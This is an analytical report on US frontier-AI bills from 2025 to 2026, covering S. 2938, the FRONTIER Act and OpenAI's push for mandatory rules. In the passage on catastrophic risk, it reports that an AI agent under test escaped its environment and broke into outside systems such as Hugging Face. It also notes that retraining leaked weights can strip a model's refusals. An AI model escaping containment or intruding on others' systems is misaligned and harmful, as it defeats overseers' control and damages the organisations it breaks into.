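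The bill would give the government more access to models than Altman had proposed. He had suggested independent auditors and published results, but not that companies hand their weights and training data to a federal department. In practice, a company that stopped cooperating would lose the right to sell its covered models, much as if an agency had suspended its licence, but it could regain that right by handing over the missing files, whatever they contained.

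Someone who wanted the 2023 licence should have found this bill fairly easy to accept, though not necessarily attractive. A licence benefits a company by settling whether it may sell a model, and possibly by reassuring customers. An Energy Department report would offer little of either benefit, and a bad one could embarrass the company or help someone suing it. OpenAI could consistently have preferred a strict test for a few future models to an open-ended duty to supply documents about the models it was already selling.

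### Is the Energy Department the right place?

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* noted that the Department of Energy has expertise in national security research and runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. It predicted that industry and civil liberties advocates would ask why Congress would give oversight to an energy agency instead of a new independent commission.

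Scientists at the department's nuclear weapons laboratories already have the clearances and classified knowledge to tell whether a model's answer about weapons is actually dangerous. A new commission would take years to acquire that expertise. Anthropic had already worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is part of the department, to test its models for nuclear risks. But the laboratories' expertise would help little in judging AI's effects on civil liberties or economic competition.

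The bill could also duplicate existing federal testing. It doesn't mention CAISI, which already had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so a company might have to put the same model through two similar sets of tests. Supporters could answer that CAISI has no power to make a company take part. Congress could give CAISI that power instead of building a second programme, but CAISI would still need the Energy Department's help with nuclear secrets.

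### Trade secrets and stolen weights

The bill has no clause protecting the confidentiality of information that developers hand over. Google and OpenAI had both raised concerns about confidentiality in their March submissions. General federal law offers some protection, since officials commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets without authority, and the government can withhold trade secrets from public records requests.

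Those laws don't stop spies, and a department that collected the weights of several leading models would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 500-billion-parameter model take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The department could reduce the risk of theft by testing the models on the developers' own secured machines, but the bill doesn't require that. The classified setting would help, and the department has long experience guarding weapons designs.

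Supporters saw the access as one of the bill's main strengths. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post on the governance site of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works to prevent catastrophe from superintelligent AI, argued that officials could not respond to advanced AI without understanding the systems and how companies made them. The post, written in a personal capacity, praised the bill for requiring disclosure of "essentially all information" about a system before deployment. The Secretary could request that information, but not every developer would automatically have to send it.

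Access to a model's weights is hard to replace with a summary. Testers who have the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals and find out what a thief could do with it. If testers can only send the model questions, its safeguards may hide those abilities. The security objection is therefore a better reason to specify where and how officials handle the weights than to withhold the weights from them altogether.

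### Delay and cost

*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, said the bill would require "testing and approval" and warned that it would divert time and money from keeping America ahead in AI. The article quoted Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI."

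The bill would give the Secretary no veto over a developer that cooperated, so Ball's description doesn't match the text. It makes more sense as a prediction of what officials might do with an undefined duty to participate, or of what Congress might do with the plan it would receive a year later. Reason also applied its cost argument to a separate liability bill that Hawley introduced the same week with Senator Durbin, and didn't estimate the cost of either bill. Lawsuits over harm to users could cost a developer far more than copying files for the Energy Department.

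The MIRI author, however, listed as one of the bill's benefits that it would set a precedent for "imposing costs, even small ones, on AI development when necessary." This would alarm a company worried about delay, because it suggests that some supporters want the government to be able to slow AI down. The author thought this could be necessary to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. Someone who doubts that danger has no reason to see the precedent as a benefit, so better drafting would not settle the disagreement.

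The bill authorises no new funding, which would also affect the delay. An understaffed programme might make few requests and let models through with little scrutiny. But if the department made developers wait for a report, the staff shortage would create a queue. A deadline for each request and a clear statement that cooperating companies may launch during testing would answer much of the objection about delay without weakening the programme's access to models.

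### Too broad and too narrow

Reason objected to including jobs, arguing that Hawley exaggerated the threat that AI would soon replace workers, and called the mention of nationalization ominous. The MIRI author welcomed that mention as proof that the senators took superintelligence seriously. The bill would only tell the department to study nationalization as an option and would give it no power to take over a company. Even so, a company might hesitate to give its weights to a department that was studying how a takeover could happen.

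The bill defines losing control very broadly. The definition includes a system that behaves "contrary to its instruction," which arguably describes a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 100. For now this would matter little, because the definition only determines what data testers collect, and finding an incident carries no penalty. If Congress later copied the definition into a licensing law, it could cover almost every model on the market.

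Others thought the bill left too much out. Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI has argued that testing before deployment "is important, but it is not enough," and also wants reports of harm after release. S. 2938 has no standing system for incident reports. Users and developers often find problems that no tester thought to look for, and the programme's yearly updates to Congress would be a slow way to report them.

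The MIRI author wanted companies to disclose information before training a model and before using it internally. An AI system might escape control, or help build a more powerful successor, without ever going on sale. The bill's confusing reference to training runs might let the Secretary ask about such a model, but a company wouldn't have to tell anyone that the model existed.

The author also wanted the permanent plan to explain how the United States could gain assurance about superintelligence projects abroad, and thought that passing the bill would make America more credible in international negotiations. Reason saw foreign competition as an argument against the bill, and warned that domestic rules would slow American companies while their rivals carried on. S. 2938 would also bind foreign developers with American customers, but not cover a Chinese model offered only in China.

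MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, endorsed the bill. Its president, Brad Carson, argued that if Silicon Valley was right that AI could surpass human intelligence, Congress had to get serious about federal oversight. That argument is especially awkward for OpenAI, whose chief executive had told the Senate in May that he expected artificial general intelligence during Trump's presidency. But the argument supports federal oversight in general more than this particular programme. Anthropic, for example, accepted the same premise but proposed that companies publish their own test results.

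### What the companies said about it

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google, Meta and the main technology trade associations are not known to have publicly endorsed or rejected S. 2938 by the end of 2025. On the scale of positions, all of them fall under "no public position found." The accounts in Axios, Nextgov, FedScoop and Reason quote no company and don't report that any declined to comment, so it is unclear whether reporters asked the companies for their views.

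Quiver Quantitative's *S. 2938*, a page on a site that collects lobbying disclosure data, listed no companies lobbying on the bill in mid-November, but that doesn't show that none were. Companies report by quarter, and the third quarter ended one day after the senators introduced the bill. Reports for the rest of the year weren't due until January 2026. The site also warns that its data may be incomplete.

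The companies' earlier statements allow only a guess at what they might have said:

| Company | Nearest earlier position | What it suggests about S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Voluntary testing, and opposition to "heavy handed" prior approval | Probable objection to compulsory participation |
| Anthropic | Federal testing capacity, and compulsory publication of safety plans and test summaries | Possible support for the aims, but it had not asked for compulsory federal testing |
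| Microsoft | Federal "pre-release reviews," but no preapproval | Possible support, if a review could not block a launch |
| Google | One federal approach and protection for trade secrets | Probable objection to handing over weights and code |
| Meta | Federal action to block state laws | Very little |

Biometric Update counted Amodei's call for disclosure as part of a "nascent consensus" that transparency and testing should be mandatory, but noted that he had not endorsed S. 2938. His remarks are weak evidence of support for the bill, because a company can publish its test methods without giving the government its model weights.

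On September 29, the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, California's governor signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed three weeks earlier. SB 53 required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, which was close to what Anthropic had proposed in July. Anthropic's different responses to the two bills might mean that it preferred disclosure to government testing, or only that SB 53 was about to become law and S. 2938 was not.

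The trade associations had given a clearer hint in May, when they opposed a New York bill on frontier models. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025) reported that NetChoice, the Business Software Alliance, CCIA and others had signed a letter against what they called a "pre-deployment regulatory regime." They would probably have disliked a federal ban on deployment too, even one that a company could avoid by cooperating. But the letter concerned a state bill, and some of the groups might have accepted similar duties from Congress in exchange for preemption of state laws, which S. 2938 did not offer.

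## January to July 2026: the Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act

At the start of 2026, the Trump administration was trying to override state AI laws, and Congress had passed no federal law to replace them. Senators had voted down the proposed ten-year freeze on state laws the previous July, and in December Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court. A preemption bill would need Democratic votes in the Senate, so it would probably have to impose some duties on developers too.

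Obernolte, who has a master's degree in AI, had spent several years pushing for a federal framework, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the preemption plan had already brought Trahan, his Democratic partner, significant pushback. Both sat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, but IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, noted that neither had a leadership role there. They therefore could not schedule a hearing on their bill.

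The lawmakers behind the Great American AI Act published their discussion draft on June 4, two days after Trump signed the order setting up voluntary reviews of frontier models. In an op-ed quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they argued that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it.

### Splitting the draft

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) covered frontier safety, school lessons on AI, layoff notices, cybersecurity and research funding. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, Saxena reported, so the sponsors divided it by subject. The Science Committee approved eleven of the resulting bills in July. The sponsors introduced the frontier safety rules as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, and that bill went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

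The split made company positions somewhat easier to interpret, because a firm could no longer seem to accept the audits by praising the research grants. But the FRONTIER Act still combined duties on developers with preemption of state law.

The sponsors changed the frontier rules considerably between June and July.

| Subject | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Official in charge | Director of CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
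| Money | $100 million a year authorised for three years, plus fees | No authorised funding; developers' fees pay for the registry |
| Who must hire an IVO | Developers with over $500 million in revenue the year before | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Tells the Attorney General within seven days | Tells the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours |
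| Emergency suspension of a model | No such power | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Reinstatement and double back pay | None |
| State laws barred | Any that specifically regulate the development of AI models | New obligations in three areas of catastrophic risk |
| Expiry | Audits, transparency rules and preemption end after three years | No expiry date |

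The bill is stricter than the draft in some ways and milder in others. It would let the government suspend a model, but far fewer companies would need an IVO. Developers would have much less time to report incidents, but the list of incidents no longer includes one broad item, "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures." That item might have required a developer to report every time a user got past a model's refusals. The bill would require a report only if the failure led to something worse, such as stolen weights or loss of control.

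### Who is covered

The lowest tier of the U.S. House of Representatives bill covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of revenue. When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report on the model's intended uses, its restrictions and the results of any catastrophic risk assessment. The developer can publish the report on the day of release, so the requirement imposes no waiting period. The developer may black out trade secrets and security details, but must explain why and send the full version to the Under Secretary.

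The compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the bill doesn't mention the computing a company uses to answer customers or to generate training data. The bill also leaves unclear whether the original training run counts when a firm adapts someone else's model. If it does, a ten-person start-up that fine-tunes a large open model could fall into the lowest tier.

A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Affiliates count, so a parent company can't avoid these thresholds by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, said the spending test would spare smaller innovators from "unnecessary federal red tape" (Jay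 Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

Because a company must meet both tests, a laboratory that had raised $20 billion from investors but had nothing to sell would stay in the lowest tier. It would have to report incidents to the government, but it would not need a safety framework or an audit, even if it were using an extremely capable model internally.

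### One developer's progress through the tiers

Northlake is an invented company. Suppose the bill became law on January 1, 2027, and the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO by the end of that year.

| Date | Operations used for its largest model | Revenue, past 36 months | AI spending, past 36 months | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2028 | 9 × 10²⁵ | $20 million | $1.2 billion | None |
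| April 1, 2028 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | $30 million | $1.5 billion | Frontier developer |
| March 1, 2029 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | $60 million | $2.5 billion | Large |
| March 1, 2031 | 4 × 10²⁶ | $6 billion | $9 billion | Large |
| September 1, 2031 | 4 × 10²⁶ | $7 billion | $10.5 billion | Very large |

In early 2028 Northlake adds 2 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning to its model, which takes the model over the threshold. Northlake must now publish transparency reports and report incidents. Its AI spending is already above $1 billion, but its revenue is too low for the next tier.

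On March 1, 2029, Northlake becomes a large developer and has 90 days, until May 30, to register, hire a compliance auditor and publish its safety framework. The framework must explain which results would count as dangerous, how the company decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and how it protects the weights. Northlake chooses its own danger thresholds, subject to minimum requirements set by the Under Secretary. The auditor can't have a financial interest in Northlake, and its fee can't depend on what it finds. Northlake must also send the government a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, unless it agrees on a different schedule with the Under Secretary.

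A company that publishes the framework ten days late could owe up to $10 million, because the maximum fine is $1 million per violation per day. Registering ten days late would cost $100,000. The 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal bill made $1 million a day the minimum fine for breaking its rules, while this bill makes it the maximum for most breaches.

In March 2031 Northlake has enough revenue for the top tier but has spent only $9 billion. Its spending passes $10 billion by September, and it must hire an IVO by November 30. The tests are recalculated on the first of each month, so Northlake could drop out of the top tier if its spending later fell.

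### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk, under the bill, is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
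- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

This is broader than the December 2024 Senate bill, which largely left out loss of control, but narrower than the 2025 bill, which covered civil liberties and labour markets. It would probably exclude a model that persuaded millions of people to change their votes, although Altman had suggested licensing models with that kind of ability. The single-incident rule also excludes a model that helps thousands of criminals steal small sums, even if the total exceeds $1 billion.

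The bill can require a report even when an event falls short of a catastrophe. On July 21, two days before the bill's introduction, OpenAI announced that an agent it was testing had escaped its test environment and broken into several outside systems, including the AI platform Hugging Face. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that one of the two models the agent used was an unreleased prototype. The bill doesn't define "loss of control," but the phrase would fit these events, and the reporting duty covers internal use. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report once it knew enough to reasonably believe that such an incident had occurred. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, cited the breakout as "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors."

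### Licences for assessors

The main difference from Altman's 2023 plan is that the FRONTIER Act licenses the assessors instead of the developers.

If an IVO concludes in a report that a very large developer's safeguards against biological misuse are inadequate, but sees no imminent danger, the developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or plans to do. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion of that response. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the government its response with the IVO's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report. The model can stay on sale throughout. The bill sets no fine for a developer that responds on time but declines to make the recommended fix. It directs the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might fill that gap.

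The IVO is under more direct pressure, because the Under Secretary must revoke its licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. The exception is if the IVO had spotted the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make, which gives it good reason to put its doubts in writing. But the developer chooses and pays its IVO, and may prefer a lenient one. The same conflict of interest damaged credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The bill requires conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly report from Congress's auditors on whether IVOs are independent. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for wilful misconduct.

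Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promoted this model of independent verification, argued that competing assessors could improve their methods faster than Congress could rewrite a law. But it also wanted the government to have more ways to make companies close known gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent." This limited power to act early is the bill's main weakness compared with the 2023 proposal, under which a licensing agency could refuse a model because its developer hadn't shown it was safe. Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary would have to find that the model was dangerous.

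### How an emergency order would work

If the Secretary made that finding, the order could stop the model's sale, internal use or further training, or restrict the model to particular customers. It would also cover modified versions and later models trained largely on the original model's outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it would do little about independent users who already had copies of an open model.

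The Secretary could issue a provisional order first and make the full finding later. The developer would usually get a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too immediate. After the order, the developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. Before a final order, courts could review the suspension only on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose up to 45 days of sales before a judge considered whether the evidence was sufficient. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could face ten years in prison.

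The bill defines "imminent" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk." A catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable, so a Secretary willing to interpret this broadly could say that any model with a serious, unrepaired weakness presents one now. That interpretation would weaken Fathom's complaint considerably, but a court might reject it because it would leave "imminent" with almost no meaning.

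The section also protects companies. An emergency order would be the only way to restrict a model on these grounds, and companies could sue officials who tried another route. Lau and colleagues describe a standoff in which the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, then lifted them around the end of June. A right to sue might have helped Anthropic, depending on the reasons the government gave, because the bill doesn't affect restrictions made for other reasons.

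### The dispute over state laws

Critics of the June draft concentrated on preemption. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that labour unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft and that House Democrats had rejected it within hours. A critic quoted by the Washington Examiner said it would give "free rein to a handful of billionaires." Sacha Haworth, director of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, told Gizmodo in *New bipartisan legislation takes a big step forward in restricting state regulation* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and gave away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws for nothing.

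She was right about the ceiling, because states could not have set stricter rules for developing models, but she overstated the rest of her complaint. The draft exempted general laws and any rule on what happens once a model is in use, so a state could still have punished an employer whose hiring software discriminated. Developers would also have had to accept audits in return for the limits on states. However, a state rule about what goes into a children's chatbot during training would have been at real risk of being blocked.

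The group also published polls showing that 56 percent of Obernolte's constituents and 63 percent of Trahan's opposed their representative's efforts to weaken state AI laws. The question asked of Obernolte's constituents described his bill as an effort "to weaken California's AI laws governing catastrophic risk," which encourages respondents to oppose it. The poll is decent evidence that voters dislike weaker rules, but not as good evidence that they would dislike a federal audit replacing a state one.

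The Illinois legislature passed its frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before the federal draft appeared. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, although the draft would have displaced it.

The sponsors responded mainly by narrowing the clause to risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The effect is clearest for California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office had said the draft would override it, according to Saxena. The law would probably survive under the bill, since its purpose isn't to reveal catastrophic risks.

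Some sponsors presented the bill as a compromise. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said he had backed the draft "so we could develop a better bill," and thought the process had worked. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the result "not perfect" but wanted a bill that could pass in that Congress. Trahan argued that developers should have "a single, clear national standard to build on."

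But the rewrite also removed the three-year limit. Under the draft, states would have recovered their powers unless Congress voted to renew the law, which would have given Congress a reason to check whether the law worked. A company could benefit more from the bill's permanent preemption of the three state frontier laws than from the draft's temporary bar on a wider range of rules.

The wording of section 9(b) leaves two more questions for the courts. It bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new" obligations, so California could argue that its existing duties aren't new. But Lori Trahan's office listed California's SB-53 among the clause's targets, so the sponsors presumably meant to override it. The second question is whether a state could regulate smaller models. The clause refers to any "AI model," but the bill's definition of catastrophic risk applies only to models above 10²⁶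 operations. If courts read the clause broadly, a developer whose models fall just below the threshold would escape both federal and state safety rules.

### Objections from safety groups

*What They're Saying*, a release from Lori Trahan's office, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, calling the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction." He also saw flaws and thought passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift." Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said the bill was meaningfully better than the draft but that important issues remained. Praise is expected in a sponsor's release, so these reservations are more informative.

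The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which studies how outsiders can check AI companies, asked the sponsors to make sure that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. The timetable shows why:

| Time after the bill becomes law | What happens |
|---|---|
| At once | States can no longer enforce the laws it displaces |
| 180 days | Commerce's main rules and incident reporting system are due |
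| One year | Large developers must have a framework, an audit and a registration |
| One year after the first IVO licence | Very large developers must have hired an IVO |

So for up to a year, a company could be free of California's requirement to publish a safety plan and not yet be subject to a federal one. The last line of the timetable is worse because it has no fixed date. The Under Secretary must write licensing rules within 180 days but has no deadline for licensing anyone. If an administration that disliked the law never licensed an IVO, the bill's strictest duty would never begin, and states would still be unable to require independent assessments of their own.

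The bill authorises no budget for the new office and describes the Under Secretary's appointment only in a definition. The December 2024 Senate bill had provided for a budget and for Senate confirmation of the person in charge. The office might also struggle to keep experienced staff. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, according to Lau and colleagues.

Another weakness is that the Under Secretary can raise the compute threshold but not lower it, although the bill directs the official to consider more efficient training methods. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations proved able to help build a biological weapon, the official could report this in the review due every two years but would have to wait for Congress to lower the threshold. Franklin's concern about red tape is a reason to be careful in lowering the threshold, but it doesn't justify barring the official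 from doing so, especially as the revenue and spending tests would still keep small firms out of the higher tiers.

### The companies in June and July

Trahan's release quotes research groups, campaigners and think tanks, but no AI developer or trade association. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google, Meta and the main associations are all listed as "no public position found" on both the draft and the bill up to the end of July, but the record is incomplete and any of them may have commented. The Los Angeles Times column suggested that the bill might not entirely please either big technology companies or safety advocates. The companies' actions on related questions give some idea of which provisions they would have liked.

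Anthropic had supported stronger state laws, which the bill would displace. It was the first major AI laboratory to endorse Illinois's SB 315, and had backed successively tougher bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, told Politico that the company wanted laws that "meaningfully" raised safety standards. In July, according to Lau and colleagues, Amodei also supported mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. That goes further than the disclosure Anthropic had proposed a year earlier and the FRONTIER Act, which requires no government test. Anthropic might therefore have welcomed the IVOs but still objected to section 9.

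OpenAI had an obvious reason to support Section 9. It wanted to align state laws around a common baseline, an approach it called "reverse federalism," and Section 9 would do that more completely than state-by-state lobbying could. OpenAI had also been asking for federal relief from state rules since March 2025. Its position on outside audits is harder to guess from its record before September, when it publicly backed them.

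At the administration's request, OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners for about two weeks while CAISI ran more tests. A White House official insisted that the government had given no formal permission and that "no such permission is required or granted." OpenAI thus accepted a short government review before a major launch, a little over a year after Altman had called a "heavy handed" approval process disastrous. The arrangement was voluntary, so the company might still oppose a law giving officials the same control.

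Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia were among more than 20 companies that signed an open letter in July urging the administration to preserve access to open-weight models. The companies were responding to talk of restrictions on such models, including Chinese ones. The FRONTIER Act contains no general restriction on open-weight models. A developer that published a frontier model's weights would have to provide a transparency report, as with any other release. The bill's emergency powers could still worry a company like Meta, because they would let the Secretary order it to stop distributing an open model.

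More than 1,100 researchers and executives at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition that month asking the government to preserve the option to "buy time to address emerging risks." They signed as individuals, and their employers had not promised to support a law that would let officials use that option.

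## August to December 2026: OpenAI's call for mandatory rules and the stalled Senate talks

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and other developers were testing got into outside organizations' computer systems. The best-known case was the July break-in at Hugging Face. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that the incidents had shown how hard it was to contain unexpected behaviour in advanced agents and had prompted calls for tighter rules.

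Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI made its first request in August, when it asked California to add requirements to SB 53, the state's transparency law for frontier developers. A year earlier, Lehane had asked Governor Newsom to let companies meet California's requirements through agreements they had already signed elsewhere. An expert told Fortune that preventing a catastrophe might be only one of OpenAI's aims.

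### What OpenAI asked Congress for

On September 9, OpenAI called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation." Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, argued that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments." Eighteen months earlier, he had proposed that developers work with federal officials on a "purely voluntary and optional" basis.

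To explain what the law should contain, Lehane referred to a blueprint OpenAI had already published. In it, OpenAI called for common testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules for reporting incidents. The company also wanted shared ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human help. It presented the blueprint as a federal framework that would build on the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

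The rules would apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems and would exempt start-ups and researchers far from the frontier. Altman had also preferred a capability threshold in 2023, but Lehane didn't say which capabilities would make a developer subject to the law. His reference to resources suggests that coverage might also depend on money, as it does in the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers.

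Lehane wanted governments to set "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop, but he did not call for licensing or say that an official should be able to refuse a release. If Congress made those limits binding, they could restrict research inside a company as well as the sale of a finished model. In the post, he did not specify who would decide that a company had reached a limit or what would happen if it carried on. For now, OpenAI would make that decision itself under its preparedness framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities.

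His most detailed request concerned break-ins by AI models. If a model in development or testing got past another organization's security without permission, and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information, its developer would have to notify the affected parties promptly in writing. OpenAI had asked California for the same duty. This notice would complement the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour report, which goes to the Commerce Department and so doesn't ensure that the victim hears about the attack. But "promptly" is much looser than 72 hours, and companies could argue over what "materially" means.

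OpenAI also endorsed four California bills that had already passed the legislature:

- SB 813, to designate organizations qualified to assess AI risks
- AB 1405, to register AI auditors and set rules for their independence
- SB 1119, to protect children and teenagers who use companion chatbots
- AB 1864, to make sellers of synthetic DNA and of the machines that produce it follow federal screening standards

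Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Newsom soon signed SB 813 and AB 1405.

Lehane identified four state bills by number but no federal one. He wrote that "several serious frontier safety proposals" were taking shape in Congress and that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar." One innocent reason for the difference was that the California texts were final and the federal ones were still changing. But endorsing a bill after it has passed is also safer, because no senator can then add an unwelcome amendment.

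The same day, OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging members to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation," according to a Punchbowl News report that LaCasse cites. In his post, Lehane said Congress should act before it adjourned and promised not to hold out for a perfect bill.

### Support for the FRONTIER Act's audits

The clearest evidence of OpenAI's position on a particular federal bill is a CBS News report that the company backed the third-party audits in the FRONTIER Act but had not endorsed the full bill.

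OpenAI is large enough to face both the bill's yearly compliance audit and continuing assessment by an IVO. Lehane's post suggests that the company would accept something like the IVO assessment. He wanted the federal government to require "independent technical assessments", with national standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information.

An IVO can't block a release, so a company can support the audits and still oppose giving anyone a veto. OpenAI's reported position doesn't show whether the company would accept the Secretary's power to suspend a model for 45 days or a federal law that left stricter state laws in force.

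Other developers may have held similar views. Saxena reported that Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said in September that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing. He didn't name the developers. He thought Congress could move quickly on those points.

### Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

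On September 12 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for its competitors. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would take in evaluators too.

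An evaluator based inside a company could spot a problem while a model was still in training, which an annual audit might miss. This resembles the IVO's continuing assessment, but an IVO would also have legal duties to the government. Under a voluntary commitment, the company can decide how much the evaluator sees, unless it gives up that power by contract.

The second proposal is hard to carry out without the government. Competitors who agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law, which generally forbids rivals to restrict output together. A statute could solve this by imposing a limit or exempting the agreement. Amodei had said in July that he supported mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, so Anthropic was asking for more than voluntary measures.

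Elon Musk, who controls xAI, replied to the essay with "Dario is right," from which it is hard to infer a legislative position. xAI's opposition to Colorado's AI Act was clearer. It had sued to stop the law, and the state rewrote it before a court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). That law dealt mainly with AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, so the lawsuit is little evidence of whether xAI would accept federal testing of frontier models.

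Zuckerberg was cooler towards the essay. He suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Companies often make this argument against a uniform rule. It has some force when a company has in fact held a model back, but one company's delay doesn't stop a competitor from going ahead. Meta was also concerned about how any federal law would affect access to open-weight models, and OpenAI shared this concern at least in part. Lehane warned that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name," and said OpenAI had signed an industry letter in favour of open models.

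Google's only relevant commitment that autumn was the White House accord of September 29, which concerned internal controls and outside auditors. The best evidence of Microsoft's position is Smith's testimony of May 2025, which favoured federal "pre-release reviews" and rejected preapproval. That position would fit an audit law better than a licensing law. Neither company is known to have endorsed a particular federal frontier bill that autumn.

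### The Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating with Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, on their own bill covering the most capable models. In 2023, Thune and Klobuchar had worked together on S. 3312, which instead regulated AI mainly by its uses. Sources close to the talks told Semafor that the main spur was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. Gold reported on September 10 in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that senators could introduce the bill as early as the following week.

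They didn't publish a text. Most of what is known about the proposal comes from Senate aides and lobbyists who described it to Reuters, and some details may have changed within days.

#### A duty of care

Developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. This is a "duty of care," the idea behind ordinary negligence law. A company would not need permission to release a model, but it would need to be able to show that it had taken reasonable precautions.

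Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) could not establish what would count as "reasonable." American courts sometimes answer that question in other fields with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A party is careless if it skips a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it lowers the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a better-isolated test environment costs $20 million and lowers the chance of a $50 billion disaster by one in a thousand. The expected saving is $50 million, so a company that declined to build it would be careless. If the chance falls by only one in ten thousand, the expected saving is $5 million and the company could reasonably spend its money elsewhere.

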